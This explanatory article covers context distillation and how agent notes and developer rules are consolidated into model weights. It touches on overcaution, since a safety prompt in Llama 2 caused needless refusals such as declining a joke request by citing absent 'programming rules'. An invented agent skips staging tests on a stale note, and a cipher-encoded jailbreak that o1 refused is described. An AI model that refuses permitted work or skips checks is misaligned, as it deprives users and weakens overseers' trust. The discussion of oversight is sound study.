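# Context distillation and the consolidation of notes into model weights

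## Prompts, notes and weights: where a model's behaviour can be stored

Context distillation trains a language model to behave as if a particular piece of text were always in its prompt. The text might be a developer's list of rules, a few worked examples, or advice that an AI agent wrote for itself earlier. After training, the model behaves this way without the text, because the behaviour is now stored in its weights. *Consolidation* is the wider term for any process that moves what a model learned from text, or kept in notes, into its weights.

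A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights and its context. The *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers inside the model, usually billions of them. Training sets these numbers, every copy of the model shares them, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. The *context* is the text the model receives while it works: the developer's instructions, the user's request, any documents or notes the surrounding software loads, and the conversation so far.

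A model with weights $\theta$, given a request $x$ and some other text $c$, assigns each possible answer $y$ a probability $p_\theta(y \mid c, x)$. Changing either $c$ or $\theta$ can therefore change the answer to the same request. Context distillation replaces the effect of $c$ with a change to the weights. It trains new weights $\theta'$ to make $p_{\theta'}(y \mid x)$, without $c$ in the input, approximate $p_\theta(y \mid c, x)$.

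An *instance* is one run of the model with its own context. A provider may run thousands of instances at once on the same weights, and none of them can read another's context unless software copies the text across.

### Why a session leaves no trace in the model

A few examples in a model's context are often enough to teach it a new notation or a company's coding conventions. The context can also hold a lot of text: the essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* equates 128,000 tokens with a 300-page book. But processing this text does not change the model's weights. The model computes intermediate results from the text and uses them to choose its next token, but those results are lost when the session ends, and the next instance starts from the same weights. The essay compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which patients keep their old memories and can follow a complicated conversation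 but form no new memories of it.

(There are experimental exceptions. The essay describes Titans, a Google Research design with a memory module that makes small updates to its own weights as it reads, most strongly when the input is unexpected. The largest Titans model had 760 million parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards.)

Forgetting between sessions is tolerable in a chatbot that answers one-off questions. It matters much more for an *agent*, a model that software runs in a loop with tools so that it can search files, execute commands and act on the results over days or weeks. *Agents that remember* (2026), a workshop page from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that an agent loses everything it learned each time its user closes a session. The usual remedy is to write things down. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that appear to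 run continuously but spend most of their time asleep. An event wakes the agent, which does some work, saves information about what happened and goes back to sleep. The saved text is what carries over to the next stretch of work.

### One lesson in three places

An invented example illustrates the differences. A company has an agent that writes and deploys code. Before a change goes live, the agent should run tests on "staging", a private copy of the live system. One afternoon the tests fail because the staging server is overloaded. The agent tries a few times, gives up, and writes a note for later sessions: "the staging tests are unreliable, skip them". The next morning an engineer repairs the server.

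During that first session, the sentence is in the agent's context, next to the failures that prompted it. It affects only one instance and is lost when the session ends.

Suppose the software also saves the line to a file of notes, and another instance reads it three weeks later. That instance can see how old the note is, run the tests once to check whether the claim still holds, and ignore the note if they pass. It can also delete the line or add that the server now works. How often models do any of this is an empirical question. An engineer who reads the file can make the same checks and edits.

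Now suppose the company trains the model on the note, or on sessions in which agents followed it. A later instance finishes a change and deploys it without running the tests. Nothing in its context mentions the tests, so it has no note whose date it could check or whose content it could question. If an engineer asks why it skipped the tests, it may only be able to guess. An instance might still run the tests if something else in its context, such as an instruction from the user, prompts it to.

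| | Current context | Store of notes | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the lesson | The instance itself, and anyone with access to the session's transcript | Any instance or person with access to the store | Nobody can read it as text; people have to infer it from behaviour or from measurements inside the model |
| Which instances it affects | One | Those that load the note or look it up | All that run on the changed weights |
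| Whether an instance can disagree | Yes, by weighing the text against everything else in the context | Yes, and it can check the note's date and origin if the store keeps them | It has no text to disagree with, though other text in its context may outweigh the tendency |
| How to delete it | End the session and discard the transcript | Edit or delete the file | Go back to earlier weights, train again, or detach the added weights if the lesson sits only there |

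A company can load the same note into every session of every agent. The note then reaches as many instances as a change to the weights would, but people can still read it as a line in a file. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a memory store that several agents can share and that the developer can make read-only for some of them. A log records which agent and which session each memory came from, and developers can return to an earlier version or remove content from the history. According to i-SCOOP, a site on business technology, permanently deleting a store removes all its memories and their past versions. If the staging note turned out to have caused a bad deployment, an engineer could use such a log to find the session that produced the note and read what the agent had seen.

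A readable note can still be out of date. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) reports a test in which the facts changed after the agent had recorded them. An agent that only ever added to its memory scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31.

### Anthropic's notes and the "dreaming" step

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (6 November 2026) keeps notes and weights strictly apart. It defines memory as knowledge that Claude gains from experience and keeps from one session to the next. The definition excludes changes to the weights, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 states explicitly in its long summary, *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026). The definition also excludes learning within a single conversation, and compaction, in which Claude summarises the older part of a conversation so that it can continue in a fresh context.

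Park's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기* (2026), a Korean digest of the same article, describes the system's layers. The bottom layer is transcripts, the raw record of what users asked and what the agent did and observed. The next layer is the notes that the agent chose to write, followed by organised forms such as a wiki of linked pages. The top layer is a short text that the software places in the context at the start of every session.

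Notes alone can change a model's performance a good deal. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude answered a series of questions by querying a database. After each attempt, it saw the correct answer and could write a note for later questions. Each question began in a new session, and only the folder of notes carried over. Park reports that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.838 with the notes and 0.655 without them.

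The quality of the notes varied between models. According to 机器之心, Sonnet 4.6, an older model, left scattered files of untested guesses, while most of Opus 5's entries gave a rule and the evidence for it. The staging note is of the weaker kind, because it generalises from one afternoon and gives no evidence. When Anthropic told the models to record only failures, Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 lost most of the benefit they had gained from memory.

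A model writing a note in the middle of a task has to predict what will matter later, and it can be wrong. Dreaming is Anthropic's name for a second pass that happens between sessions. According to Anthropic's *Dreams* documentation, Claude reads an existing store of notes alongside transcripts of past sessions, then writes a new store with duplicates merged and outdated or contradicted entries replaced. The old store is left unchanged, so a developer can compare the two and discard the new one. Dreaming can also draw on several agents' sessions together, which, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, reveals recurring mistakes that no single agent could notice. Dreaming only reads and writes text, unlike other methods named after sleep that change a model's weights during an offline phase.

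The clearest case of a corrected note comes from the video game *Pokémon Red*, which Claude played with a folder of notes. The route runs through Mt. Moon, a cave system entered from the west and exited to the east. A one-way ledge near the entrance drops the player back onto the road they came by. Claude used a nearby building, the Pokémon Center, as its landmark, and at some point it wrote down that the building was east of the mountain, when it is actually to the west. According to 机器之心, Claude walked out of the building, announced that the mountain was behind it, recorded Mt. Moon as finished, and a few steps later went over the ledge. Its navigation tool did not show the drop, so Claude decided that it had walked too far west and kept the false note.

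Anthropic's researchers ran the dreaming step on the folder that contained the error. Claude compared the notes with the session record, found the mistake and rewrote the entry. With the corrected notes, it went straight back to Mt. Moon and eventually reached Cerulean City on the far side. In the run that kept the wrong note, Claude returned to the earlier road three times and wrote that it had better stop going in circles. After receiving an automatic reply to continue, it retreated to the previous town, and it never reached Cerulean City.

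This is one mistake and one pair of runs, so it shows that such a repair can happen but not how often. The repair also depended on a transcript that contained the truth. The staging note would be harder to catch, because the transcript from that afternoon does show the tests failing, and a dream that compared the note with that session alone would find that they agree. The contradiction would appear only in the logs of later sessions in which an agent ran the tests anyway and saw them pass, and there will be no such logs if every agent obeys the note.

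Errors matter most in the top layer because a wrong note there enters the context of every session. This is one reason Anthropic keeps the layer short. Its coding agent, Claude Code, loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file and uses them as an index to the rest.

### From notes to training

Notes work well, but there are still reasons to train a model on them. Text in the context takes up space and requires computation each time a model reads it. Models also follow long instruction files less reliably, as Claude Code's documentation warns. A note in a lower layer doesn't help an instance that doesn't think to look for it. More speculatively, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that learning in context probably recombines abilities the model already has, while changes to the weights could build new ones.

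*Prosaic Continual Learning*, another essay, takes the opposite view, that notes can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, because a day of work is very little data to train on and a successor model can inherit its predecessor's files. The essay makes a rough calculation for a model with a million-token context, half of which it needs for the current task. At ten tasks a day and 1,000 tokens of new notes per task, the other half fills up after 50 days, by which time a better model may be available to compress the notes. The arithmetic seems mostly sound to me, but a reply beneath the essay points out that documentation published on the open web can end up in the next generation's training data, so notes can reach the weights without anyone intending it.

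Engineers can deliberately train a model on notes by *finetuning* it, which means training it further after its main training, usually on a much smaller and narrower set of examples. Finetuning can adjust all the weights, or it can leave them unchanged and train an *adapter*, a small set of added weights that engineers can store and remove separately. The common kind of adapter is called LoRA.

In context distillation, the *teacher* is the model that has the text in its context and supplies the target, and the *student* is the model that learns to match that target without the text. The two may start out as the same model. In the staging example, the teacher has the note in its context and skips the tests, and the student learns to skip them without the note.

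*Catastrophic forgetting* is the loss of earlier abilities or knowledge when a model trains on new material. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes it as the usual result of trying to update a model's weights while the model is in use.

A *disposition* is a behavioural tendency that comes from the weights and needs no text in the context. The safety claim is that training on notes turns text that one instance could read and reject into a disposition that later instances already have. The open questions are whether the available methods do this and how far developers could notice or reverse it.

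## How context distillation works

Context distillation began as a way to save space in the prompt. In 2021, language models mostly continued whatever text they received, so a developer who wanted a helpful assistant had to show the model how one would respond. Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did this for models of up to 52 billion parameters, using a prompt of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words, in which the assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate (*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, 2021). The prompt improved the models' answers, but it filled most of the 8,192 tokens the models could take in, and they had to process it again for every conversation.

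Their solution was to finetune the model until it no longer needed the prompt. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

$$L(\theta)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here $C$ is the prompt, which stays the same throughout training, and $X$ is a passage from a large collection of ordinary text. The teacher is $p_0$, the original model with its weights frozen, and $p_0(X\mid C)$ is the probability it gives to the passage after reading the prompt. The student is $p_\theta$, which sees only the passage. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a single next token it is

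$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_a q(a)\ln\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$$

where $q(a)$ and $p(a)$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token $a$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree exactly and positive otherwise.

Askell and colleagues ran the prompted 52-billion-parameter model over each passage once and stored its 50 most probable next tokens at every position, with their probabilities. They grouped all other tokens into a 51st category. They then trained student models to reproduce these probabilities on the same passages without the prompt. Half the passages were general pretraining text, and half were questions and answers from Stack Exchange, formatted as dialogues. They used the same stored probabilities for students of every size, so a small student learned to imitate both a larger model and the effect of the prompt.

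### Reading a prompt and training on it

Finetuning the model on the 14 conversations would be simpler, but it gives a different result. Askell and colleagues show why with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its context predicts, almost with certainty, that 64 comes next. A model finetuned on the list learns that texts tend to go 1, 2, 3. With enough training, it became very confident at continuing a sequence, but it never learned to start a new text with 64.

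When the list is in the context, the model treats it as the beginning of the current text, whereas training treats it as a sample of what texts are like. Likewise, finetuning on the conversations mainly makes similar conversations more likely, but the developer wants an assistant that acts as if those conversations had just taken place. Also, 14 conversations are very little data, and a model trained hard on so little can lose other abilities.

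The distilled models came close to the prompted ones on many tests, though not all. For example, both continued sentences with less toxic text than the plain model did, and by similar amounts at the larger sizes. Contractors who compared answers side by side preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues treat as weak evidence of a small loss. The distilled model's advantage over plain finetuning on the prompt shrank a lot when Askell and colleagues included a couple of example conversations in the finetuned model's input.

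The prompt improved the models' scores on tests of harmlessness even though it contained no example of an assistant refusing a dangerous request. A model's response to a text can go beyond what the text contains, and distillation uses that response as its target.

Askell and colleagues also suggested that developers could apply the method repeatedly, though they did not try this. They likened it to loading the model with a long-term memory or "pseudo-identity". Training an agent on its own notes in several rounds is close to this idea.

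### The staging note in numbers

The note about the staging tests shows what the loss does. Suppose an agent has finished a change and must either run the tests or skip them. With the note in its context, the teacher skips with probability 0.9. Without the note, the student skips with probability 0.3, since agents sometimes cut corners anyway. (These numbers are invented.)

The 2021 loss uses the *forward* KL divergence, which weights each disagreement by the teacher's probabilities:

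$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.3}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.7}\approx 0.79$$

The unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. Swapping the two models gives the *reverse* KL divergence, which weights by the student's probabilities:

$$0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.9}+0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.1}\approx 1.03$$

Forward KL is large when the student rarely does something the teacher often does, and reverse KL is large when the student often does something the teacher rarely does. Reverse KL is higher here because the student runs the tests 70% of the time and the teacher only 10%.

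A model computes a score, or *logit*, for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. Training moves the logits against the gradient of the loss. For forward KL, the gradient on an option's logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's, so for skipping it is $0.3-0.9=-0.6$. Because this is negative, the update raises the score for skipping. If the student can match the teacher, enough of these updates make it skip nine times out of ten without any note.

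Now suppose the teacher disregards the note, perhaps because the claim rests on a single bad afternoon. It then skips with probability 0.3, as it would without the note. The divergence is zero and so is the gradient, $0.3-0.3=0$, so training doesn't change the student.

The teacher may also follow the note only partly. If it skips the tests with probability 0.5, the gradient is $-0.2$, and the student ends up skipping them half the time. If it tries the tests once and skips them only when they fail, the student can learn that routine.

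### A response or a text

Context distillation trains the student to reproduce the teacher's response to a text, whether the teacher obeys the text or rejects it. This complicates the safety claim, because the instance that gets to read the text and reject it is the teacher, during training, and later instances inherit its response.

The student learns the note's source, date or reasons only where these changed the teacher's outputs on the training inputs. Suppose a dated note contains advice to skip the tests, and the teacher trusts only notes less than a week old. If every training session takes place within that week, the teacher skips the tests in all of them. The student then has no example showing that the advice expires, and it may still skip the tests a year later. If the training sessions also include later dates, and the student can see those dates, it can learn the cut-off.

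Training on the text itself has no step in which a model responds to it. The usual loss for finetuning on the note is $-\ln p_\theta(\text{note})$, which falls as the note's own words become more probable. For each word, the gradient on the correct token's logit is the model's probability for that token minus one. If the model gives "unreliable" a probability of 0.6, the gradient is $-0.4$. If the model finds the word implausible and gives it 0.01, the gradient is $-0.99$. So a surprising claim gets a larger push than an expected one, and it makes no difference whether the model would have rejected the note on reading it. (Raising the probability of a sentence is not the same as making a model act on it. Synthetic document finetuning, which trains on many generated documents that treat a claim as true, is a way of closing that gap.)

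*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) makes the same distinction between finetuning a model on a body of text and distillation, which trains the model to reproduce the outputs it would have given with that text in its context.

This distinction can be less clear in real training pipelines, where engineers often train the student on a selection of the teacher's answers instead of all of them. If they keep only the sessions in which the teacher followed the note, the student learns to follow it even if the teacher mostly ignored it.

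### Scratchpads, instructions and overwriting

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) generalized the technique in *Learning by Distilling Context*. A developer supplies task inputs, a prompt template for the teacher, a shorter one for the student, and a way to extract the final answer from the teacher's output. The teacher works through each input with its full prompt, and the student learns to give the extracted answer directly.

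This allowed them to remove text that the model writes for itself, as well as text that a developer writes. They first taught a small model to add numbers of up to eight digits on a scratchpad, writing out each step before the answer. With the scratchpad, it was right 93% of the time. They then trained the same model to give only the sum. Its accuracy without a scratchpad rose from 0 to 95%, while two other ways of training on the same data reached 72% and 61%. The skill also transferred a little to simple word problems that required addition, on which a larger model given similar training improved from 17% to 30%.

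Here the student is deliberately trained to produce only the final number, without the working that the teacher wrote out. If the sum is wrong, an engineer has no steps to check.

Snell and colleagues also distilled task instructions, using an 11-billion-parameter model and ten language tasks. Before distillation, the student scored 9.0 without instructions on a measure of overlap with reference answers, because nothing indicated which task to do. After distillation it scored 34.7, against 43.4 for the teacher, recovering about three quarters of the gain from the instructions with an eleventh of the tokens.

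Some of the prompts also explained why particular example answers were right or wrong. These explanations helped the teacher on only some tasks. Across the ten tasks, the more the teacher benefited from reading the explanations, the more the student tended to benefit from distilling them ($r=0.75$). Ten tasks is a small sample, but this correlation is what one would expect if distillation transfers the teacher's response to the explanations.

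They also compared distillation with direct training on a text, using the task of turning English questions into database queries. For distillation, the teacher read a few worked examples and the student learned from the teacher's outputs on new questions. For direct training, the model trained on the worked examples themselves. With four examples, the distilled model got 22.1% of the queries correct and the directly trained model got 13.4%. With eight, they got 27.9% and 18.9%, and the teacher got 28.2%. All the worked examples were correct, so the test shows that distillation can get more out of good text, but not how either method handles bad text.

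A developer will eventually want to replace an instruction that is already in the weights. Snell and colleagues tested this by teaching a model to associate four tasks with four numbers, so that it would do the right task when given only the number. They then shuffled the numbers and distilled again. The second round worked only when every number appeared with text from all four tasks. The student then scored 70% with the correct number and 16% with a wrong one, so it was following the number. When each number appeared only with text from its own task, the scores were 68% and 61%, because the student had learned to recognise the task from the text and was largely ignoring the number.

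The same could happen with the staging note. If every training session that involves skipping tests comes from one code project, the student might learn to skip tests in that project, in any project that uses the same programming language, or everywhere, because the teacher's outputs fit all three rules.

Each change of instructions also requires another round of training. In *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, Mu, Li and Goodman (2023) consider this the basic drawback of the approach. They write the loss as a divergence between two models' answers to a request, the form that most later work uses. *Prompt Baking* (2024) minimises the same kind of divergence on answers that the prompted model generates.

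### Training on the student's own answers

All of these methods are off-policy, meaning the student trains on text it did not write, either from an existing collection or from the teacher. This causes a problem when the student is used, because it then builds each answer on its own previous words. One early mistake can lead to a situation that its training text didn't cover.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, have the student write the training answers itself. Their algorithm repeats the following steps:

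1. Take a request $x$ and the text $c$ that the student should absorb.
2. Let the student write an answer $y$ to $x$, without seeing $c$.
3. Give the teacher $c$, $x$ and the student's answer, and compute its probabilities for the next token at every position in that answer.
4. Compute the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher at each position, and average over the answer.
5. Update the student's weights to reduce this average.

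The loss, with $|y|$ for the number of tokens in the answer and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$, is

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

The student generates all the text in this process and the teacher only evaluates it, so if the student starts a wrong answer, the training signal applies to that answer.

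Reverse KL is chosen for a separate reason. A student without the text may be unable to copy everything the teacher does with it. Forward KL still makes the student put some probability on everything the teacher might produce, and Ye and colleagues argue that this makes its answers too diffuse and encourages hallucination. Reverse KL lets the student concentrate on a few outputs to which the teacher gives high probability. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, give the example of a teacher whose distribution has two humps and a student that can only form one. Forward KL produces a wide hump that covers both and puts a lot of probability in the gap, where the teacher has little, while reverse KL produces a narrow hump on one of them.

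In the main experiments, $c$ was a list of lessons that a model had written for itself, one after each practice problem it solved. The model didn't see the correct answer to any of the maths problems. The researchers joined the lessons into one text and tried many such texts on other problems. The table gives results, as percentages, for the texts that did best, using Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Frozen Lake and Sokoban are small puzzle games described in text. Instruction following is measured by IF-Eval, a benchmark unrelated to the lessons.

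| | Original model | Lessons in context | Off-policy distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| Frozen Lake | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Sokoban | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| Instruction following after maths training | 81.3 | n/a | 80.4 | 80.8 |
| Instruction following after Frozen Lake training | 67.3 | n/a | 65.4 | 66.7 |
| Instruction following after Sokoban training | 82.8 | n/a | 82.3 | 82.4 |

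Both kinds of distillation gave the student the full benefit of the lessons and slightly more. Ye and colleagues attribute the extra gain to the additional practice problems the student saw during training. Some of it may also come from how they chose which version of the student to report. They saved a version every two steps and reported the one with the highest test accuracy, which biases the comparison with an untrained model in the student's favor.

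The advantage of on-policy over off-policy training is consistent but small. Each game score comes from 128 games, so the gap in Sokoban amounts to three games. Instruction following fell by at most 0.6 points after on-policy training and 1.9 after off-policy training. When the researchers picked lessons at random instead of by score, the ordering was the same but the gains over the original model were smaller. On-policy training was also ahead in most cases when they distilled system prompts that MetaSPO, a separate optimisation method, had tuned for medical questions and for spotting harmful content.

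One lesson that Ye and colleagues print shows how little of a note's content needs to carry over into the weights. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a grid and must avoid holes, which the map marks with an H. The lesson correctly advises avoiding the squares marked H but wrongly describes them as walls. A player that takes them for walls will make mostly the same moves as one that knows they are holes, so the training signal barely distinguishes between the two.

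Smaller models scored lower with the 8-billion-parameter model's lessons in their context, but they improved when the larger model had the lessons in its context and they learned from its responses. The student benefits because the larger model makes better use of the lessons than the student can.

Keeping the teacher fixed also helps. In the experiments above, the teacher's weights were frozen. When the teacher instead changed along with the student, so that each update also changed the student's target, accuracy in Sokoban fell from 53.9% to 18.8%, and some runs diverged.

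### Tendencies are easier to distil than facts

Ye and colleagues' off-policy baseline uses teacher-written answers and forward KL, while their own method uses student-written answers and reverse KL. Because both the answers and the KL direction differ, it is unclear which change produces the gain.

Cho, Jeon and Choo (2026), in *Adaptive-Policy Distillation*, tested all four combinations, and for a different purpose: getting the facts in a document into a model's weights. Their first test used a list of 64 random codes, which a model could not possibly know without having seen the list. Reverse KL learned slowly regardless of who wrote the training answers. The cause is visible in its gradient. For the logit of token $a$, this is

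$$p(a)\left[\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\right]$$

where $p$ is the student and $q$ the teacher. The student's own probability multiplies everything else, so a token that the student considers very unlikely gets almost no push.

This makes little difference for the staging note, because the student already skips the tests 30% of the time. The reverse-KL gradient is $-0.64$, close to the $-0.6$ for forward KL. Suppose instead that the note records the staging server's new address, and the student gives the correct first token a probability of 0.001 where the teacher gives it 0.9. The forward-KL gradient is then $-0.90$ and the reverse-KL gradient is about $-0.009$, a hundred times weaker.

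A second difficulty with student-written answers is that the student has to learn a code from front to back. If the code is ABCD and the student begins with X, the rest of that answer only trains it to continue after X. It has to get A right before it can practise B. With forward KL, student-written answers worked for short codes but failed for codes longer than a few dozen tokens.

The pattern held on real documents. In one test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered questions about biomedical papers. It scored 1 when its first guess was right and less when the right answer came lower in its list. It averaged 0.151 without any training and 0.748 with the paper in context. On-policy distillation with reverse KL brought it to 0.324. Keeping the student-written answers but switching to forward KL gave 0.450, and forward KL with fresh teacher-written answers gave 0.464. Cho and colleagues'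 method, which adjusts both choices token by token, did best at 0.486, but this was only a little over half of the gain from having the paper in context.

These experiments measure how fast a model learns within a fixed budget, and reverse KL might eventually catch up, since both directions have the same ideal solution. The two groups' results are also compatible, because Ye and colleagues distilled strategies their models could already carry out to some degree, while Cho and colleagues distilled information their models did not have. The best direction may also depend on other details. Song and Zheng note that SDFT, another on-policy method, has a reverse-KL derivation but worked better in practice with forward KL.

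An agent's notes usually mix the two kinds of content. For example, an agent might write that the staging server has too little memory until the upgrade on the 14th, and that agents should skip the tests. If the results from question answering carry over to notes like this, a model trained on-policy with reverse KL would learn to skip the tests well before it learned the date. This is an extrapolation, but it is worrying because a later instance would need the date to know when to stop skipping them.

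### When the text comes back

In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran on-policy context distillation in 14 combinations of model and task, then tested each student with and without the original text. In eight of the 14, putting the text back made the student noticeably worse, which should not happen if the student has fully absorbed the text.

Before training, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answered 60.0% of medical questions correctly without a system prompt and 73.2% with one. After distillation, it scored 74.8% without the prompt and 65.3% with it. In one version of Sokoban, a distilled model won 51.0% of games without the distilled text and 32.8% with it.

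This can happen because the loss compares the student with the teacher only when the student lacks the text, so it does not constrain what the student does when it has the text. In the staging example, training brings the student to a 0.9 probability of skipping when there is no note. The student's behavior with the note in its context is a side effect of that training.

Wang and colleagues also report how often the text turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The rate was as high as 15.7% for medical questions and 41.2% in Frozen Lake. Some of the Frozen Lake reversals may be due to chance, because the games involved random sampling and a student could win once and lose the next time even if nothing had changed. For the question-answering tasks, the researchers always took the most probable next token, so those reversals come from the text. All the experiments used a single training run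 per setting.

Their remedy adds a second term to the loss:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,c)\big)$$

This term penalises the student for answering differently with the text than without it. The version without the text serves as a fixed reference, so the term changes only the behaviour with the text. It reduced the rate of reversals in 12 of the 14 settings, and by an average of 7.2 percentage points across all 14. It did harm where the student could still gain from reading the text. In one Frozen Lake setting, the win rate with the text fell from 86.5% to 70.1%.

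The remedy could make it harder for a developer to correct a model through its notes, because it trains the student to behave the same whether or not it sees a particular text. Wang and colleagues tested this only with the original text, so their results do not show how the student would respond to a corrected version. If the staging note were changed to say that the server works again and agents should run the tests, the student might read the correction properly, or it might have learned to pay less attention to anything that looks like the note.

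### Letting the teacher write a few words

On-policy training is also slow. In late 2026, Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues traced part of the problem to what happens after the first few words of an answer. In *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*, they measured the divergence between student and teacher at each position in student-written answers. In a set of chemistry questions, it was 3.3 times as high in the first quarter of an answer as in the last. The student writes without the source text and drifts into generalities, and the teacher then predicts much the same generalities because it has to continue from the student's words.

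In the staging example, a student might begin its answer with "Next I will run". The note matters a great deal for predicting the word "run". But once the student has written that word, even a teacher that takes the note into account will mostly predict a sentence about running tests, so the remaining positions teach the student very little about skipping them.

In speculative self-distillation, the student generates the text by default, and software compares the two models' predictions before every token. Where they differ by more than a set threshold, the teacher generates that token, and then the student continues. The loss (forward KL in these experiments) still applies at every position. A low threshold gives ordinary off-policy training, and a very high one gives on-policy training. As the student learns, differences above the threshold become rarer, so the teacher generates fewer tokens.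 In one experiment, the teacher's share fell from as much as 43% to between 1% and 5%.

Across three question-answering tasks, the method came within 1.4 percentage points of on-policy accuracy or slightly exceeded it, while training on 38% to 69% fewer tokens. On the chemistry questions, it matched on-policy training after about 130 minutes instead of 414. Cho and colleagues' method also uses the teacher mainly where the two models disagree, and they found that intervening strongly at under 4% of tokens was enough to get most of the improvement. Both results suggest that the effect of a text on a model's answers is concentrated in a small number of words.

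Talaei and colleagues also measured forgetting by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on chemistry and testing it on six general benchmarks. Its average score fell by 6.6 points after off-policy training, 4.5 after on-policy training and 1.4 after speculative self-distillation. Nearly all of the gap between the last two comes from IF-Eval, the instruction-following test that Ye and colleagues used. The original model scored 72.9 on it, the on-policy student 49.5 and the speculative student 66.8.

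The 23-point fall is much larger than the 0.6 points or less that Ye and colleagues saw with on-policy training. The studies differ in models, training data and the direction of KL, and Talaei and colleagues found hardly any forgetting when they tried a newer Qwen3 model. Training on the student's own answers evidently doesn't always protect its other abilities. The ability that suffered here is the one a developer would rely on to override an unwanted habit with an instruction.

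## Training a developer's rules and chosen character into a model

Developers also use context distillation on their own rules, so that a model follows them in every conversation. When a rule is only in the prompt, a user can type something that overrides it, and anyone who downloads the model can leave the prompt out. In principle, training the rule into the weights avoids both problems.

### Llama 2's safety prompt

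Meta released the chat model Llama 2-Chat in July 2023. Like most chat models of the time, it learned from human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a *reward model* learns to predict their choices as a score, and reinforcement learning (RL) makes high-scoring answers more likely. RL works poorly when the model almost never gives a good answer to begin with. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, used context distillation to get the model started on the hardest requests:

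1. Take an adversarial request, meaning one that someone wrote to draw out an unsafe answer.
2. Put a short safety instruction in front of it, for example that the model is a responsible assistant. Software varies the adjective ("responsible", "respectful", "wise").
3. Let the model answer.
4. Score this answer and the model's ordinary answer with a reward model for safety, and keep the new answer only if it scores higher.
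5. Finetune the model on the request and the new answer, without the safety instruction.

Meta's annotators had also sorted the requests by type of risk, which allowed more specific instructions. For misinformation, Meta instructed the model to refute the false claim, give evidence and point to other sources. These specific instructions raised the safety scores more than the general ones did.

The fourth step was added because the safety instruction had side effects. On harmless requests, the instruction made answers worse and caused needless refusals, so Meta used the method only on adversarial requests. Even on those, the instruction could spoil a good answer, because the model gave it too much weight and fell back on vague, general concerns. Keeping only the answers that scored higher limited this damage. However, the published evidence for the method is a rise in scores from the same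 reward model that selected the answers, so it is hard to tell how much safer the model became.

One printed example is a request for a "silly guide" to convince someone that the moon landing was faked. With the misinformation instruction in its context, the model declined because the request went against its "programming rules". A student trained on this answer learns to refuse a joke request and to cite rules that are no longer in its prompt.

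Touvron and colleagues measured needless refusals only for their safety training as a whole. The model refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests. It refused far more often on a set of 210 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as one asking how to make a sweet called "Christmas Crack".

The trained model still benefited from a safety prompt. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, point out that Meta used one in all its evaluations of Llama 2-Chat. They sent the 7-billion-parameter version 400 direct harmful requests, and it gave very harmful answers to 2.75% of them without the prompt and none with it. They then finetuned the model on school maths problems. When they left the safety prompt out of this training, the rate rose to 11.0% in tests without the prompt and 1.1% in tests with it. When they included the prompt in both training and testing,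 the rate was 18.1%. A safety prompt can therefore offset some of the safety lost in later training, as long as that training doesn't include the prompt.

### Learning to recall the rules

In Llama 2, the student learned only from finished answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In this method, the student also learns from the chain of thought.

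OpenAI began with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. For each training request, it put the relevant part of its safety specification in the system prompt. The model then wrote a chain of thought that referred to the specification, followed by an answer. A reward model with access to the specification filtered the results. OpenAI then removed the specification from the prompts and finetuned the model on the remaining requests, chains of thought and answers. Finally, it trained the model with RL, using the same reward model.

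Snell and colleagues trained their model to answer without a scratchpad, whereas OpenAI trained its model to produce the reasoning as well as the answer. The model has to refer to the rules in its reasoning without having them in its context, so it learns both their content and how to apply them. According to OpenAI, earlier methods used the rules only to label answers, so the model had to infer the rules from examples.

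In one published example, a user sends the model o1 a request in a simple letter-substitution cipher and tells it not to print the decoded text. The hidden request is for a website payment method that the police can't trace. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the message, identifies the trick, goes through the policy on helping people break the law, and concludes that it should refuse.

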